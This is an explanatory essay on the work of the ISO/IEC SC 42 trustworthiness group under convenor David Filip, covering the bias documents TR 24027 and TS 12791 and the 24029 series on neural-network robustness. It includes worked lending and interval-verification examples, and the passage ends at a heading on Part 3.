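# David Filip on the SC 42 trustworthiness documents: bias, robustness, controllability and explainability

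## David Filip, the working group and the kinds of document it issues

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the committee that writes international standards on artificial intelligence. It is part of JTC 1, the information technology committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) formed in 1987. SC 42 first met in April 2018. By November 2025 it had 39 published standards and 46 projects under way, according to Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. It also advises other ISO and IEC committees whose subjects, such as machinery and health care, now involve AI.

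Working Group 3 (Trustworthiness), or WG 3, is the SC 42 working group that deals with the properties that affect whether people can rely on an AI system: bias, robustness, human control, transparency, explainability and risk. Ireland provides its convenor and secretariat, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 Structure* from NSAI, the Irish standards body. David Filip has been the convenor since October 2018.

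WG 3's documents include a report on bias (TR 24027), a series on the robustness of neural networks (24029), and specifications on controllability (TS 8200) and explainability (TS 6254). Each document's type, indicated by the letters before its number, determines what it can require of a developer.

### Filip and the job of convenor

Filip earned a doctorate in analytic philosophy at Masaryk University in 2004 and came to AI from the translation industry, where he edited standards for exchanging translated text between programs. When he began leading WG 3, he was a research fellow at ADAPT, a digital technology centre at Trinity College Dublin. He left in January 2021 for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and the conference organiser CPDP lists him as Huawei's Senior Director of Standards and Industry Development. He still represents Ireland on SC 42, which experts join through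 national standards bodies regardless of who employs them. He heads the Irish delegation there and on the European committee for AI standards.

A convenor runs the group's meetings, tracks its projects and reports to the parent committee, but the member countries make the decisions. For example, Filip arrived at SC 42's plenary in Versailles in October 2024 with plans for five new projects, including one on watermarking and one on the reliability of AI systems. By the end of the week, according to his *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024), three needed more work. The other two went to SC 42, which agreed to put both to a ballot of its members despite objections. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a ballot on the reliability project, and Germany and the United Kingdom opposed one on a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. ISO/IEC JTC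 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record both sets of objections and the vote that gave Filip another term as convenor, from 2025 to 2027.

At the same meeting SC 42 reappointed the editors, who lead the drafting of each text. Filip edits none of the documents on bias, robustness, controllability or explainability, so their wording is poor evidence of his own views, and his statements in interviews do not commit the group. He influences the work through what he puts on the agenda and what he reports as missing.

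### Reports, specifications and standards

WG 3 issues three kinds of document. A Technical Report (TR) surveys a subject and sets no requirements, so a company cannot comply with or breach one. A Technical Specification (TS) can set requirements and suits a field that is still changing. An International Standard (IS) is a full standard.

The route to a full standard is long. A group may begin with a preliminary work item, which does little more than let it explore an idea. Member countries then have twelve weeks to vote on a formal new proposal. SC 42 can start a Technical Report more simply, by passing a resolution at a plenary. If the proposal succeeds, the experts write a working draft and then a committee draft, on which the countries comment. A specification then needs one more successful ballot, while a standard must pass two more stages, as a draft international standard and as a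 final draft.

These votes count only the countries that vote yes or no. SC 42's members voted 23 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to launch a proposal on risk management for generative AI. Filip reported this as a mandate of 79.3% (23 of 29). Counting abstentions, it would have been 57.5% (23 of 40).

The timetable is slow even when little goes wrong. A taxonomy of AI transparency, ISO/IEC 12792, has taken at least three and a half years. National bodies approved the project in February 2022, with a committee draft planned for a year later, a draft standard for the end of 2023 and publication for February 2025. In October 2024 the group was still working through comments on the draft standard. In September 2025 the document was "under publication", according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin on AI standards for which the European Trade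 Union Confederation provides the secretariat.

The fullest public account of how WG 3 chooses among the three kinds of document is in *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI*, a 2021 book chapter by Lewis, Filip and Pandit. Most of the chapter is about an ontology, a formal map of concepts, that people could use to check where two AI standards, laws or company policies overlap or clash. Lewis, Filip and Pandit proposed it because they feared that the many such documents then in preparation would contradict one another. They took SC 42's planned standard for AI management systems as their starting point. The chapter also explains why SC 42's documents take the forms they do.

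Their main reason, they wrote, was that few areas of AI were mature enough for a full standard. WG 3 then had only three standards in progress, on risk management, a quality model for AI systems, and formal methods for testing neural networks. They said the last was feasible in a fast-moving field because the mathematics underneath neural networks is stable and well studied, even if the engineering is not. Where industry or society urgently needs requirements but the research is still in flux, as with explainability, the group uses a Technical Specification. This needs one round of national approval instead of the two required for a standard, but by their account the committee must turn it into a full standard or withdraw it three years after publication.

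WG 3's later publications reflect the maturity rule. By October 2024 the group had published ten documents: five Technical Reports, two Technical Specifications and the three full standards that Lewis, Filip and Pandit had named in 2021.

This is a sensible way to avoid writing bad practice into a standard, but it is awkward for readers looking for safety guidance, because the less engineers understand a problem, the weaker the document that covers it. The least understood problems tend to get a survey or nothing at all.

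### The first survey and the meaning of trustworthiness

WG 3's first survey of its own field was TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence*, edited by Orit Levin and published in May 2020. According to ISO (2020), it covers ways to establish trust in AI systems through transparency, explainability, controllability and the like; engineering pitfalls and the threats that typically come with them, with possible mitigations; and ways to assess and achieve availability, resiliency, reliability, accuracy, safety, security and privacy. The scope expressly excludes levels of trustworthiness, so the report gives developers a list of concerns but no threshold at which a system counts as trustworthy enough.

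In a statement that ADAPT (2021) reproduced, Filip said AI systems had to be "trustworthy, technically robust, controllable and verifiable over their entire lifecycle", and he called the report the first of many works towards that end. In October 2024, the group's list included a preliminary project on "trustworthiness fact labels".

TR 24028 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Lewis, Filip and Pandit add that the term can apply to services, products, technology, data and organisations. They also note that SC 42 deliberately chose to treat trustworthiness as a matter of engineering and management rather than write ethical norms as such.

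The most important terms in the definition are "verifiable" and "stakeholders' expectations". The first means that someone must be able to check that the system behaves well, so good intentions are not enough. The second means that the standard of success comes from people outside the system, and on this point the chapter distinguishes trustworthiness from quality. Both cover much the same properties (robustness, reliability, safety, security and so on), and Lewis and colleagues call them competing paradigms. In quality work, stakeholders explicitly help define the requirements, whereas in trustworthiness work, people's unstated expectations can also shape the criteria.

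A hospital that buys diagnostic software, for example, can write its requirements into the contract. The patient whose scan the software reads has signed nothing and specified nothing, yet on the trustworthiness view the patient's expectations count too. This is an attractive feature for AI, where the people affected by a system are often not its customers. (The committee's vocabulary is not entirely tidy. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique trustworthy AI* reproduces a list of twelve characteristics of trustworthiness from TR 24028, and "quality" is one of the twelve.)

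Somebody still has to turn unstated expectations into criteria that a tester can apply. This is hard but possible for a familiar kind of failure, such as a loan system that turns down one ethnic group more often. If the failure is new and few people have thought about it, there may be no expectation definite enough to verify. The definition allows WG 3 to cover such failures but doesn't give the group a method for finding them.

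### Which dangers the standards are for

Interviewed for *It's all about trust*, an ISO magazine article of late 2019, Filip said his impression was that "people fear AI for the wrong reasons". He said they imagine doomsday at the hands of "some malicious artificial entity". He thought it a far bigger issue that a deep-learning system, because nobody can see into it, will make a decision that a human should have checked but did not. In his view, standards can never guarantee trust, but a committee can break trustworthiness down into aspects such as transparency, robustness and privacy, and recommend good practice for each.

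Earlier that year Peter Cihon of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied long-term risks, had assessed the same committee in *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon 2019). He judged WG 3 the most pertinent of SC 42's groups, and SC 42 a more promising venue than IEEE, the engineers' association that was writing rival AI standards. But he thought that ISO's AI work aimed mainly at market efficiency and IEEE's at ethical concerns, and that both might miss other goals, such as a culture of responsible deployment and the use of safety specifications in fundamental research. He also observed that the leading AI laboratories that shared these concerns were largely absent from the committees.

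Cihon's reasoning is based on incentives. Some standards spread without enforcement because everyone gains when phones or shipping containers are compatible. Others, such as pollution standards, require a firm to take on a burden for the benefit of outsiders, and these need an enforcer such as a regulator, a big customer or an auditor. Customers exert less pressure on practices further removed from an ordinary sale. They can insist that a product be robust, but hardly any can insist on how a laboratory conducts its experiments before there is a product. Cihon concluded that a standard for safety in basic research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the AI community.

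Filip's side has a decent reply, part of which comes from Cihon, who lists explainability, robustness and systems that fail safely among the useful subjects for standards. Cihon suggests that such standards could lower long-term risk if they draw money away from opaque and unsafe methods. Unchecked decisions by opaque systems are a serious problem both now and in the long term. If a far more capable system went wrong, part of the reason would be that a human couldn't see what it was doing. A committee that works by consensus can also only write down methods that its experts agree on, which in 2019 ruled out most of what long-term safety researchers wanted.

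But Filip's contrast leaves out much of what worries those researchers. Cihon discusses risks ranging from biased systems to threats to human survival, and the mechanism he emphasizes is competition between countries and between laboratories that cut corners on safety. None of this requires a malicious machine, and having a human check individual decisions does not affect what happens inside a laboratory before deployment. Filip's remark is from 2019, and the examples around it in the article are systems that recommend restaurants or help diagnose cancer.

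In *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020), Filip and his co-authors warned that AI might develop faster than standards could be made. They expected some states to resist anything that seemed likely to slow a strategic technology. They also thought that the few companies holding the largest data sets might skew the consensus, and that standards which depend on shared moral values would run into real differences between cultures. These are reasons to expect modest documents from SC 42.

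Judging by WG 3's programme, Cihon's worry has proved fairly well founded. Going by their titles, none of the ten documents the group had published by October 2024 is about the conduct of AI research. That month Filip listed the characteristics of trustworthiness that the group had yet to cover, starting with "Safety (in general)" and then the robustness of AI systems other than neural networks.

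The first entry, still outstanding in 2024, is safety beyond functional safety. Functional safety is a well-established discipline in which engineers identify the hazards of a machine in operation and reduce each risk to a tolerable level. WG 3 had already published a report on it, TR 5469. A joint group with an IEC committee now works on the subject, and a three-part successor to the report, ISO/IEC 22440, is in development. The entry is only three words on a slide, so we cannot tell how Filip would define the rest of safety, but it shows that he, as convenor of the trustworthiness group, regarded it as a gap.

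### What force the documents have

WG 3's documents are voluntary, and ISO sells them. The 43-page TR 24028 cost 196 Swiss francs. Governments and large customers can still require compliance with a standard, and Cihon describes several ways they do. World Trade Organization rules oblige member states to base their technical regulations on any suitable international standards, though only for products and related processes. Governments also write standards into purchasing contracts, and multinational firms demand them of suppliers. His best example of success is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, at a cost that could exceed $100,000 per facility. He adds that it has clearly not solved the world's larger environmental problems.

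The European Union has a stronger mechanism, the harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law in question. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the EU's AI Act at the European Commission's request. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said in July 2025 that these standards offer developers legal certainty, and that Europe needs some of its own, aligned with the international ones but fitted to its regulation (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). An ISO/IEC document does not gain this status through publication, or even through European adoption. JTC 21's members voted 21 to 0, with 5 abstentions, to adopt the international standard on AI management systems directly, but the presumption of compliance would still depend on a citation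 in the Official Journal.

This explains why Filip's 2024 report lists, under "key issues", the need for standards with verifiable requirements that are suitable for harmonisation with regulations. A survey cannot serve that purpose because it contains nothing to comply with. Filip evidently cares about this theme; his talk at a webinar of the British standards body BSI was titled "From transparent to verifiable". Verifiable requirements add to transparency by specifying what result an outsider should look for.

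In October 2024, WG 3 revised the scope of a planned standard on AI-enhanced nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices. The old scope included processes for self-assessment or third-party audits. The group deleted that passage to stay neutral on conformity assessment, so that the standard would set requirements without specifying who checks them.

In September 2025 ETUC reported that the European committee JTC 21 had split its planned trustworthiness standard in two because parts of it were moving at different speeds. Human oversight, transparency and logging were further along than accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of notices about standards work, carries an appeal for experts to contribute requirements on accuracy and robustness. Drafters still had to resolve more than 1,300 comments on risk management drafts and more than 1,100 on quality management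 drafts.

All of this concerns the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, come under separate obligations that took effect in August 2025, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risks, including loss of control over the model. The Commission and the EU's AI Board accepted a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to show compliance with these obligations. Independent experts drew up the code outside the standards committees, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

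## Bias: Technical Report 24027 and the specification that followed

Adam Leon Smith edited both of WG 3's documents on bias. The first, ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), is a 39-page survey of where bias comes from, how to measure it and how to reduce it. It covers the whole life of a system, from data collection to use, with special attention to systems that help people make decisions. The second, TS 12791, came out in October 2024 and concentrates on reducing bias.

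### Bias and fairness

TR 24027 uses the word "bias" neutrally, without the everyday implication of a fault, for any "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. Treatment includes perceiving and predicting as well as deciding. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, needs bias in this sense. For example, a loan model that treated every applicant alike would give them all the same answer.

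The problem is therefore unwanted bias, which the introduction to TR 24027 describes as bias that is not part of the system's objectives. Taken literally, this description does not cover a lender who deliberately excludes an ethnic group, because the exclusion is one of the objectives. The report's examples support a better reading, in which a difference is unwanted if it is unfair or harmful in its context. Harmful cases include hiring systems that favour one gender and voice assistants that fail to recognise people with speech impairments. A self-driving car that regularly mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants has a harmless bias, as long as it avoids both equally well. Context also determines whether profiling by age is acceptable, since it may be unacceptable in a job application but essential in choosing a medical treatment.

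TR 24027 lists a more contentious example as a positive effect of bias, in which developers of a hiring system deliberately favour one gender to make up for its historical underrepresentation in a profession. Many people would disagree that this is positive, and the practice could be unlawful in some countries.

The report keeps fairness separate from bias. It uses "bias" for the inputs and building blocks of a system and "fairness" for the effects on people. A university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them but can still be fair. A policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased, but qualified candidates would think it unfair. The report also lists common kinds of unfair effect:

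- withholding opportunities or resources from some people
- working less well for some people than for others
- reinforcing stereotypes
- demeaning people
- over-representing or under-representing groups, or leaving them out altogether

Technical Report 24027 describes fairness as treatment that respects "established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not come from favouritism or unjust discrimination. This description is shaky because an established norm can be discriminatory. The report does not define fairness, on the ground that ideas of it differ between cultures, generations and political opinions. This is probably the only honest position for a committee that votes by country, but it leaves developers without a definition to guide their choice of fairness measure.

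### Where unwanted bias comes from

TR 24027 traces unwanted bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions. People who write a system's rules may write ones that suit themselves rather than its users. Data may leave out part of the population or be poorly labelled. It may also show Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when an analyst pools the groups. Engineers also add bias when they choose an algorithm, its settings or the features (the measurable properties a model uses to make predictions).

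These causes overlap, as the report's example from language processing shows. Written language contains society's prejudices, and word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers according to how people use them, can amplify those prejudices. If a developer uses the embeddings as features in a second model, that model is exposed to the same problem, because of both the data and the developer's choice of features. An investigator who finds one source of bias should therefore expect others. Bias can also arise without prejudice, as when a broken sensor puts false readings into the training data.

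Removing an obvious source may not be enough either. A system for screening CVs that rewards years of continuous service puts carers returning to work at a disadvantage, even if it has no information about who is a carer. It can also mark down casual workers with many short contracts. The report warns that attempts to remove bias can perpetuate or amplify it, so developers have to recheck the results after each correction.

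One of the human biases is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and ignore contrary information even when that information is correct. Filip worried in 2019 about decisions that a human should have checked but did not. Automation bias complicates that worry, because a check by someone who habitually defers to the machine does little to catch its errors.

### The measures and a lending example

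The report's section on measures is about three pages long. It starts with the confusion matrix, a table that counts right and wrong decisions of each kind, and goes on to equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality. The formulas below are the standard ones for a lender with two groups of applicants, A and B. P(approve | A) is the probability that the lender approves an applicant from group A.

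**Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates:

P(approve | A) = P(approve | B)

**Equality of opportunity**, or equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay:

P(approve | would repay, A) = P(approve | would repay, B)

**Equalised odds** requires this and also equal approval rates among the people who would not repay:

P(approve | would not repay, A) = P(approve | would not repay, B)

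Researchers usually call the last condition on its own predictive equality.

The following example is invented and does not come from TR 24027. Groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 in A and 30 in B would repay. In both groups, the system approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 24 |
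| Would not repay, approved | 8 | 14 |
| Total approved | 56 | 38 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 63% |

Equalised odds holds, because the 80% and 20% rates are the same for both groups. Demographic parity fails, because the lender approves 56 people in A and 38 in B. Approval is also a weaker sign of repayment in B, where 63% of approved applicants repay, compared with 86% in A.

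A better model would not remove the conflict. Even a perfect one, which approved everyone who would repay and nobody else, would approve 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the approval rate among those people and f the approval rate among the rest. The group's overall approval rate is then

tp + f(1 − p) = f + p(t − f)

If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the approval rates can match only when t equals f. The lender would then be approving good and bad risks equally often, and the model would be useless. The share of approved applicants who repay is

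tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

If t is above zero and p differs between the groups, this matches only when f is zero, which means the lender never approves anyone who would default.

To make the approval numbers match, the lender must either make more bad loans or refuse more people who would repay. Approving 56 people in group B means approving 18 more. Only 6 of the people it refused there would repay, so at least 12 of the new loans would go bad. If the lender instead cuts group A to 38 approvals, it must refuse at least 10 people who would have repaid, because only 8 of the people it approved there would default.

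People can reasonably disagree about which of these outcomes is fair. An applicant in group B who would repay has the same chance as her counterpart in A, and may be satisfied with that. Somebody who sees group B receiving about a third fewer loans may not be, particularly if past discrimination is the reason that fewer people in B can repay. The lender will care most about the defaults. (The lender also has a practical difficulty, which is that it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate the figures that equalised odds depends on.)

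ISO/IEC's example of such a conflict is a system that awards university scholarships. The admissions office wants the awards spread fairly across regions, while a professor wants one for a particular student with the right research interest. The report concludes that a design can't always satisfy everyone, so it is important to be explicit about priorities and assumptions to select the right measures.

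This is good advice because it would make our lender write down whether it cared more about equal access to loans or equal treatment of people who would repay, and somebody could then challenge the choice. But the report offers methods for finding and treating bias "given particular criteria", and it has no rule for the hard part, which is deciding whose criteria should prevail. Two lenders could follow the advice carefully and still choose opposite measures.

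### Treatment and the second document

The last part of TR 24027 describes how to treat bias at each stage of a system's development and use. Before development, developers should identify stakeholders, bring in experts from other disciplines, document their data sources and settle the acceptance criteria. During development, they can improve labels, adjust training or use adversarial methods. In a common adversarial method, a second model is trained to predict a person's group from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct. Testing includes checks on samples of labels and trials with users, and monitoring continues after release. ISO/IEC's summary for practitioners also recommends considering intersectionality, meaning that a system may treat older women badly, for example, even if its results for women and for older people look acceptable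 separately.

WG 3 then turned this material into a specification. ISO/IEC justified the project by saying that no international standard defined the appropriate steps for treating unwanted bias. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, takes its types of bias from TR 24027 and arranges its advice by the stages of a system's life. It replaces the long survey of causes and measures with sections on procurement, risk management, adjusting data, disposing of old systems, training techniques, using pre-trained models, and handling bias when several organisations share the work.

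Some of the new definitions are useful in themselves. Coverage bias occurs when the population in a data set differs from the population about which the model makes predictions. For example, a lender might train its model on city dwellers and then use it in the countryside. An at-risk group is a set of people whom unwanted bias can harm. According to a note, new at-risk groups can emerge through the use of AI, so a developer who checks only the familiar categories of race and sex could miss the people whom the system harms.

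TS 12791 incorporates requirements from other standards on data quality and test documentation, but its introduction is mild for a specification. It describes "good practises" and steps that "can be taken" rather than steps a developer must take.

TS 12791 applies only to classification, which assigns a category such as "acceptable risk", and regression, which predicts a number such as a borrower's future income. TR 24027 also discusses clustering (grouping similar items without labels) and systems that follow hand-written rules. The introduction to TS 12791 doesn't explain the narrower scope. The reason is probably that in both classification and regression, a tester can usually compare the output with a known answer and see whether the errors fall more heavily on one group of people. The restriction would also fit the group's habit of writing firmer documents only where the methods are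 mature.

### The ballots and the current status

The project began in February 2022 and took nearly three years. In his October 2024 report to SC 42, Filip explained that the group had moved the project to a 36-month timetable to allow a second ballot on the draft with the European committee JTC 21. ISO/IEC opened that ballot on 19 June 2024. Members voted 28 for and 1 against, with 11 abstentions, or 97% approval excluding abstentions.

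Filip himself says little about bias. In the October 2024 report, he only gives the timetable, reports the vote and lists bias among seven subjects that the group's recent work addresses. He offers no opinion there on what counts as fair or which measure a developer should use.

European bodies adopted TR 24027 in 2023 and TS 12791 on 12 November 2024, according to CEN/CLC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). Adoption does not make either one a harmonised standard, and JTC 21 is writing a separate European standard, prEN 18283, whose title includes "requirements for managing bias". The draft was still in development in November 2025, according to the *Technical Standardization Data Sheet Trustworthy AI* (2025) from ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards institute.

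By June 2026, ISO/IEC had not replaced the 2021 text of TR 24027 or the first edition of TS 12791. A "TR 24027:2026" exists, but it appears to be a national edition rather than a revision. Singapore Standards eShop's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026) lists it as a Technical Reference under the country's biomedical and health standards committee. The next decision is likely to concern TS 12791. Under the three-year rule that Lewis, Filip and Pandit described, SC 42 would have to turn it into a full standard or withdraw it around October 2027.

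### Where the guidance runs out

Neither document's scope includes a limit on the difference between groups. In the lending example, a developer who wants to know whether 56 approvals against 38 is tolerable will have to look elsewhere, perhaps to the law on discrimination. The omission makes sense because ISO/IEC describes the techniques in TS 12791 as "agnostic of context", and a single limit could hardly suit both a bank and a hospital. But it leaves developers to set their own acceptance criteria, and a company that finds a large difference has a strong incentive to set lenient ones.

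Another weakness of TR 24027 is that its fairness measures are much less useful for text-generating models than its list of unfair effects. The report appeared a year before ChatGPT, but the list suits chatbots quite well, since generated text can stereotype people, demean them or leave them out. Equalised odds, equality of opportunity and predictive equality are harder to apply because they all compare a decision with a correct answer, such as whether a borrower repaid, and there is no such answer for a short story about a nurse.

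Demographic parity doesn't require a ground truth, so a tester could ask a language model for a thousand stories about nurses and count how many of the nurses are women. The tester would still have to decide whether the right share was half or the share among real nurses. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how the stories portray the women, and a different prompt might produce a different count.

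TS 12791 applies to language models only when they are used as classifiers. If a bank adapts one to sort loan applications into good and bad risks, the specification applies, including its section on pre-trained models. It does not cover letters that the same model writes to refused applicants, even if they are more condescending to one group than to another.

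## Robustness of neural networks: the 24029 series

An AI system is robust if it keeps performing well when conditions change, for example when fog obscures a self-driving car's view of the road. The 24029 series covers how to check this in neural networks. It consists of a 2021 survey, a full 2023 standard on mathematical proof and a draft standard on statistical testing. Arnault Ioualalen edits all three.

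### The survey, TR 24029-1

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1* (2021) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so the workflow in this survey begins with a goal. A goal such as "robust to inputs unlike the training data" is too vague, because the same network could pass or fail depending on which inputs the tester picked. The developer also needs to specify a metric and a domain, the range of inputs the network should handle. The developer then plans the tests, runs them and decides whether the network passes. If it fails, the developer returns to whichever earlier step needs fixing.

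Statistical methods start from a data set and a measure of performance, such as the share of images a classifier labels correctly. The tester measures performance on ordinary data and again under changed conditions, and calls the system robust if the drop is small enough. The resulting number is reproducible, but it depends on the test data, and ISO/IEC concedes that there is no general method for judging whether a data set is relevant.

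A system that passes every test can still fail in use. If 3,000 random tests drawn from the conditions of use produce no failures, a statistician can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. (This is a textbook rule and does not come from the survey.) A system that makes a million decisions could therefore get nearly a thousand wrong, and an attacker would search for those errors deliberately.

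In formal methods, the developer uses a mathematical description of the network to try to prove that a property holds for every input in the domain. These methods suit questions such as whether a controller always stays within its safety bounds. A proof covers untested inputs, but only those in the domain.

Empirical methods rely on observation and expert judgement, through field trials, testing after the fact and benchmarking. Experts may notice problems that no metric covers, but another panel might judge the same network differently, and the network's behaviour in untested scenarios remains unknown. ISO/IEC treats the three approaches as partial indicators and expects developers to combine them.

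Formal methods are best at assessing stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input varies. ISO/IEC notes that a stable system can still fail to be robust. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "car" is perfectly stable, but its accuracy collapses when the pictures no longer show cars.

The survey also covers adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to fool a network. ISO/IEC describes these failures as built into deep networks and not simple to fix, and says the known defences work only to a certain degree.

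### Proving a property: ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) is a full standard on formal methods. The developer describes the network as a mathematical function and states the requirement in mathematical terms. A verification tool then returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

ISO/IEC's introductory example is a network that labels a picture "car", and the question is whether changing any one pixel could alter the label. For a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, a developer could answer this without a proof by testing all 261,120 possible changes. But if every pixel may get one shade lighter or darker, there are up to 3^1,024 versions of the picture, a number with 489 digits. That is too many to test, but a proof might cover them all.

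The standard describes four properties that a developer can check. The sensitivity example below is invented, and the others are ISO/IEC's.

| Property | What the developer checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same when the input varies | A photo of a car keeps its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees |
| Sensitivity | How far the output moves when the input varies | A temperature forecast moves by no more than one degree |
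| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most | The wheels matter most in identifying a vehicle |
| Reachability | Whether a system controlled by the network can get into particular states | An aircraft avoids every collision state |

(A note to the definition of sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when an input change is informative. This looks like a slip, since it contradicts the definition itself.)

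Stability and sensitivity have firm requirements. For stability, the developer must define the domain, the possible outputs and the expected behaviour, and the property has to hold throughout the domain, not just on the test data. Anyone who uses the result to compare two networks must give both the same task, domain and objective. But the clauses on these properties set no minimum size for the domain, so a developer can satisfy them by proving stability for rotations of half a degree instead of 5 degrees.

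Relevance concerns whether a network gets the right answer for acceptable reasons. This leaves more to judgement, and experts can disagree about it. ISO/IEC recommends deciding in advance how to resolve such disputes, for example by a vote.

Reachability is the most ambitious of the four because it covers a sequence of actions. The developer must supply a model of the environment that describes how each action changes the system's situation, so the result depends on the accuracy of that model. For example, a proof that two aircraft never collide does not apply in crosswinds if the model leaves them out.

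Developers must also decide how widely a guarantee should apply. A local guarantee covers only variations of one sample, such as rotations of one photo. A global guarantee covers all possible inputs, and is easier to specify when each input has a meaning, such as the distance between two aircraft, than when the inputs are pixels.

The choice of method depends largely on the network's architecture. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they behave like a linear formula within each of many regions. Solvers and optimisation methods work on these networks. If a network uses mostly binary values, a developer can translate it into a logical formula. The standard also covers using formal methods throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring. Deploying a network on different hardware can change its arithmetic, so a proof about the original may not hold for the deployed version.

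### A worked interval calculation

The following example is invented. A tiny network has two inputs, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, and each may vary by 0.1 in either direction. Its score is

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Interval arithmetic, one of the simplest formal methods, works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

- x1 is between 0.5 and 0.7, and x2 is between 0.3 and 0.5
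- x1 − x2 is between 0 and 0.4
- x1 + x2 − 0.5 is between 0.3 and 0.7
- y is therefore between 0.3 and 1.1

This proves that y stays above 0.2 but not that it stays above 0.4, although it does. Neither ReLU receives a negative value here, so the formula simplifies to y = 2x1 − 0.5, and the true range is 0.5 to 0.9.

The estimate is too wide because the method treats the two terms separately. To get 0.3, x2 would have to be 0.5 in the first term and 0.3 in the second, and it can't be both. The method neither proves that y stays above 0.4 nor gives a counterexample.

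A developer can get a tighter bound by cutting the range of x2 into equal pieces of width w and repeating the calculation for each, which makes the lower bound 0.5 − w. Two pieces give exactly 0.4, which is not quite enough, but four give 0.45, which proves the claim. This takes little computation for one input, but if ten inputs each needed four pieces, there would be 4^10 combinations, or just over a million. Better tools reduce the work by tracking inputs that several terms share, so that x2 cancels here as it does in the algebra.

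### Is the mathematics stable enough for a standard?

In their 2021 chapter, Lewis and colleagues argued that neural networks warranted a full standard because the underlying mathematics was stable. They expected industry to benefit from provable properties of networks in both current and future applications. On this view, the methods of proof would not become obsolete even if engineers changed what they built every year.

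This view has considerable merit. The interval calculation above will still be valid in thirty years. The standard names a verification method called CROWN, and α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 neural network verification competition, descends from it. Competitors also share standard file formats for networks and the properties they want to prove.

The meaning of a proof is stable, but the argument does not address how much computation it takes to find one. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. ISO/IEC acknowledges problems of scale in the introduction to the standard and calls the use of formal methods on neural networks "fairly recent".

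The competition gives some idea of how much computing time verification takes. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, after an eighth team withdrew. Each benchmark is a set of related questions, such as whether a classifier gives the same label to every slightly altered version of a picture. The organisers capped the total time for each benchmark at six hours, enough for 100 questions of 3.6 minutes each. A correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned none and a wrong answer lost 150.

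The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool produces an input that breaks the property.

One benchmark used VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The benchmark was in the extended track because fewer than half the participants voted to include it in the main one. The team behind another verification tool, NNV, added a statistical method that works better on larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues describe neural network verification as an open problem despite years of effort.

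Language models are even harder to verify. They are transformers, which use self-attention to set how much each part of a text influences the others. A simple ReLU network has fixed weights, but in self-attention the influence of one word on another depends on the text itself, so a verifier has to bound products of uncertain quantities, and the errors build up quickly. ISO/IEC identifies self-attention as the most challenging part of a transformer to verify and describes a method that breaks each layer into simpler operations. α,β-CROWN and a rival, PyRAT, both support transformers, but supporting an architecture is much easier than proving something useful about a chatbot with billions of parameters.

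Text also makes the requirement harder to write. If each word in a 20-word prompt has five acceptable alternatives, there are about 95 trillion versions of the prompt. A verifier might manage to cover them together, but it still needs a precise requirement to prove. For a film-review classifier, the requirement is that all versions get the same label. This doesn't work for a chatbot, because two good answers can have hardly a word in common, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "gives no dangerous advice" that a solver could check.

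The 2021 chapter therefore makes a good case for standardising a method. The case is most convincing for small networks whose inputs have clear meanings, such as those that help aircraft avoid collisions. The chapter gives little reason to expect that developers can apply the method to the systems that now attract the most concern.

### Part 3 and the preliminary Part 5

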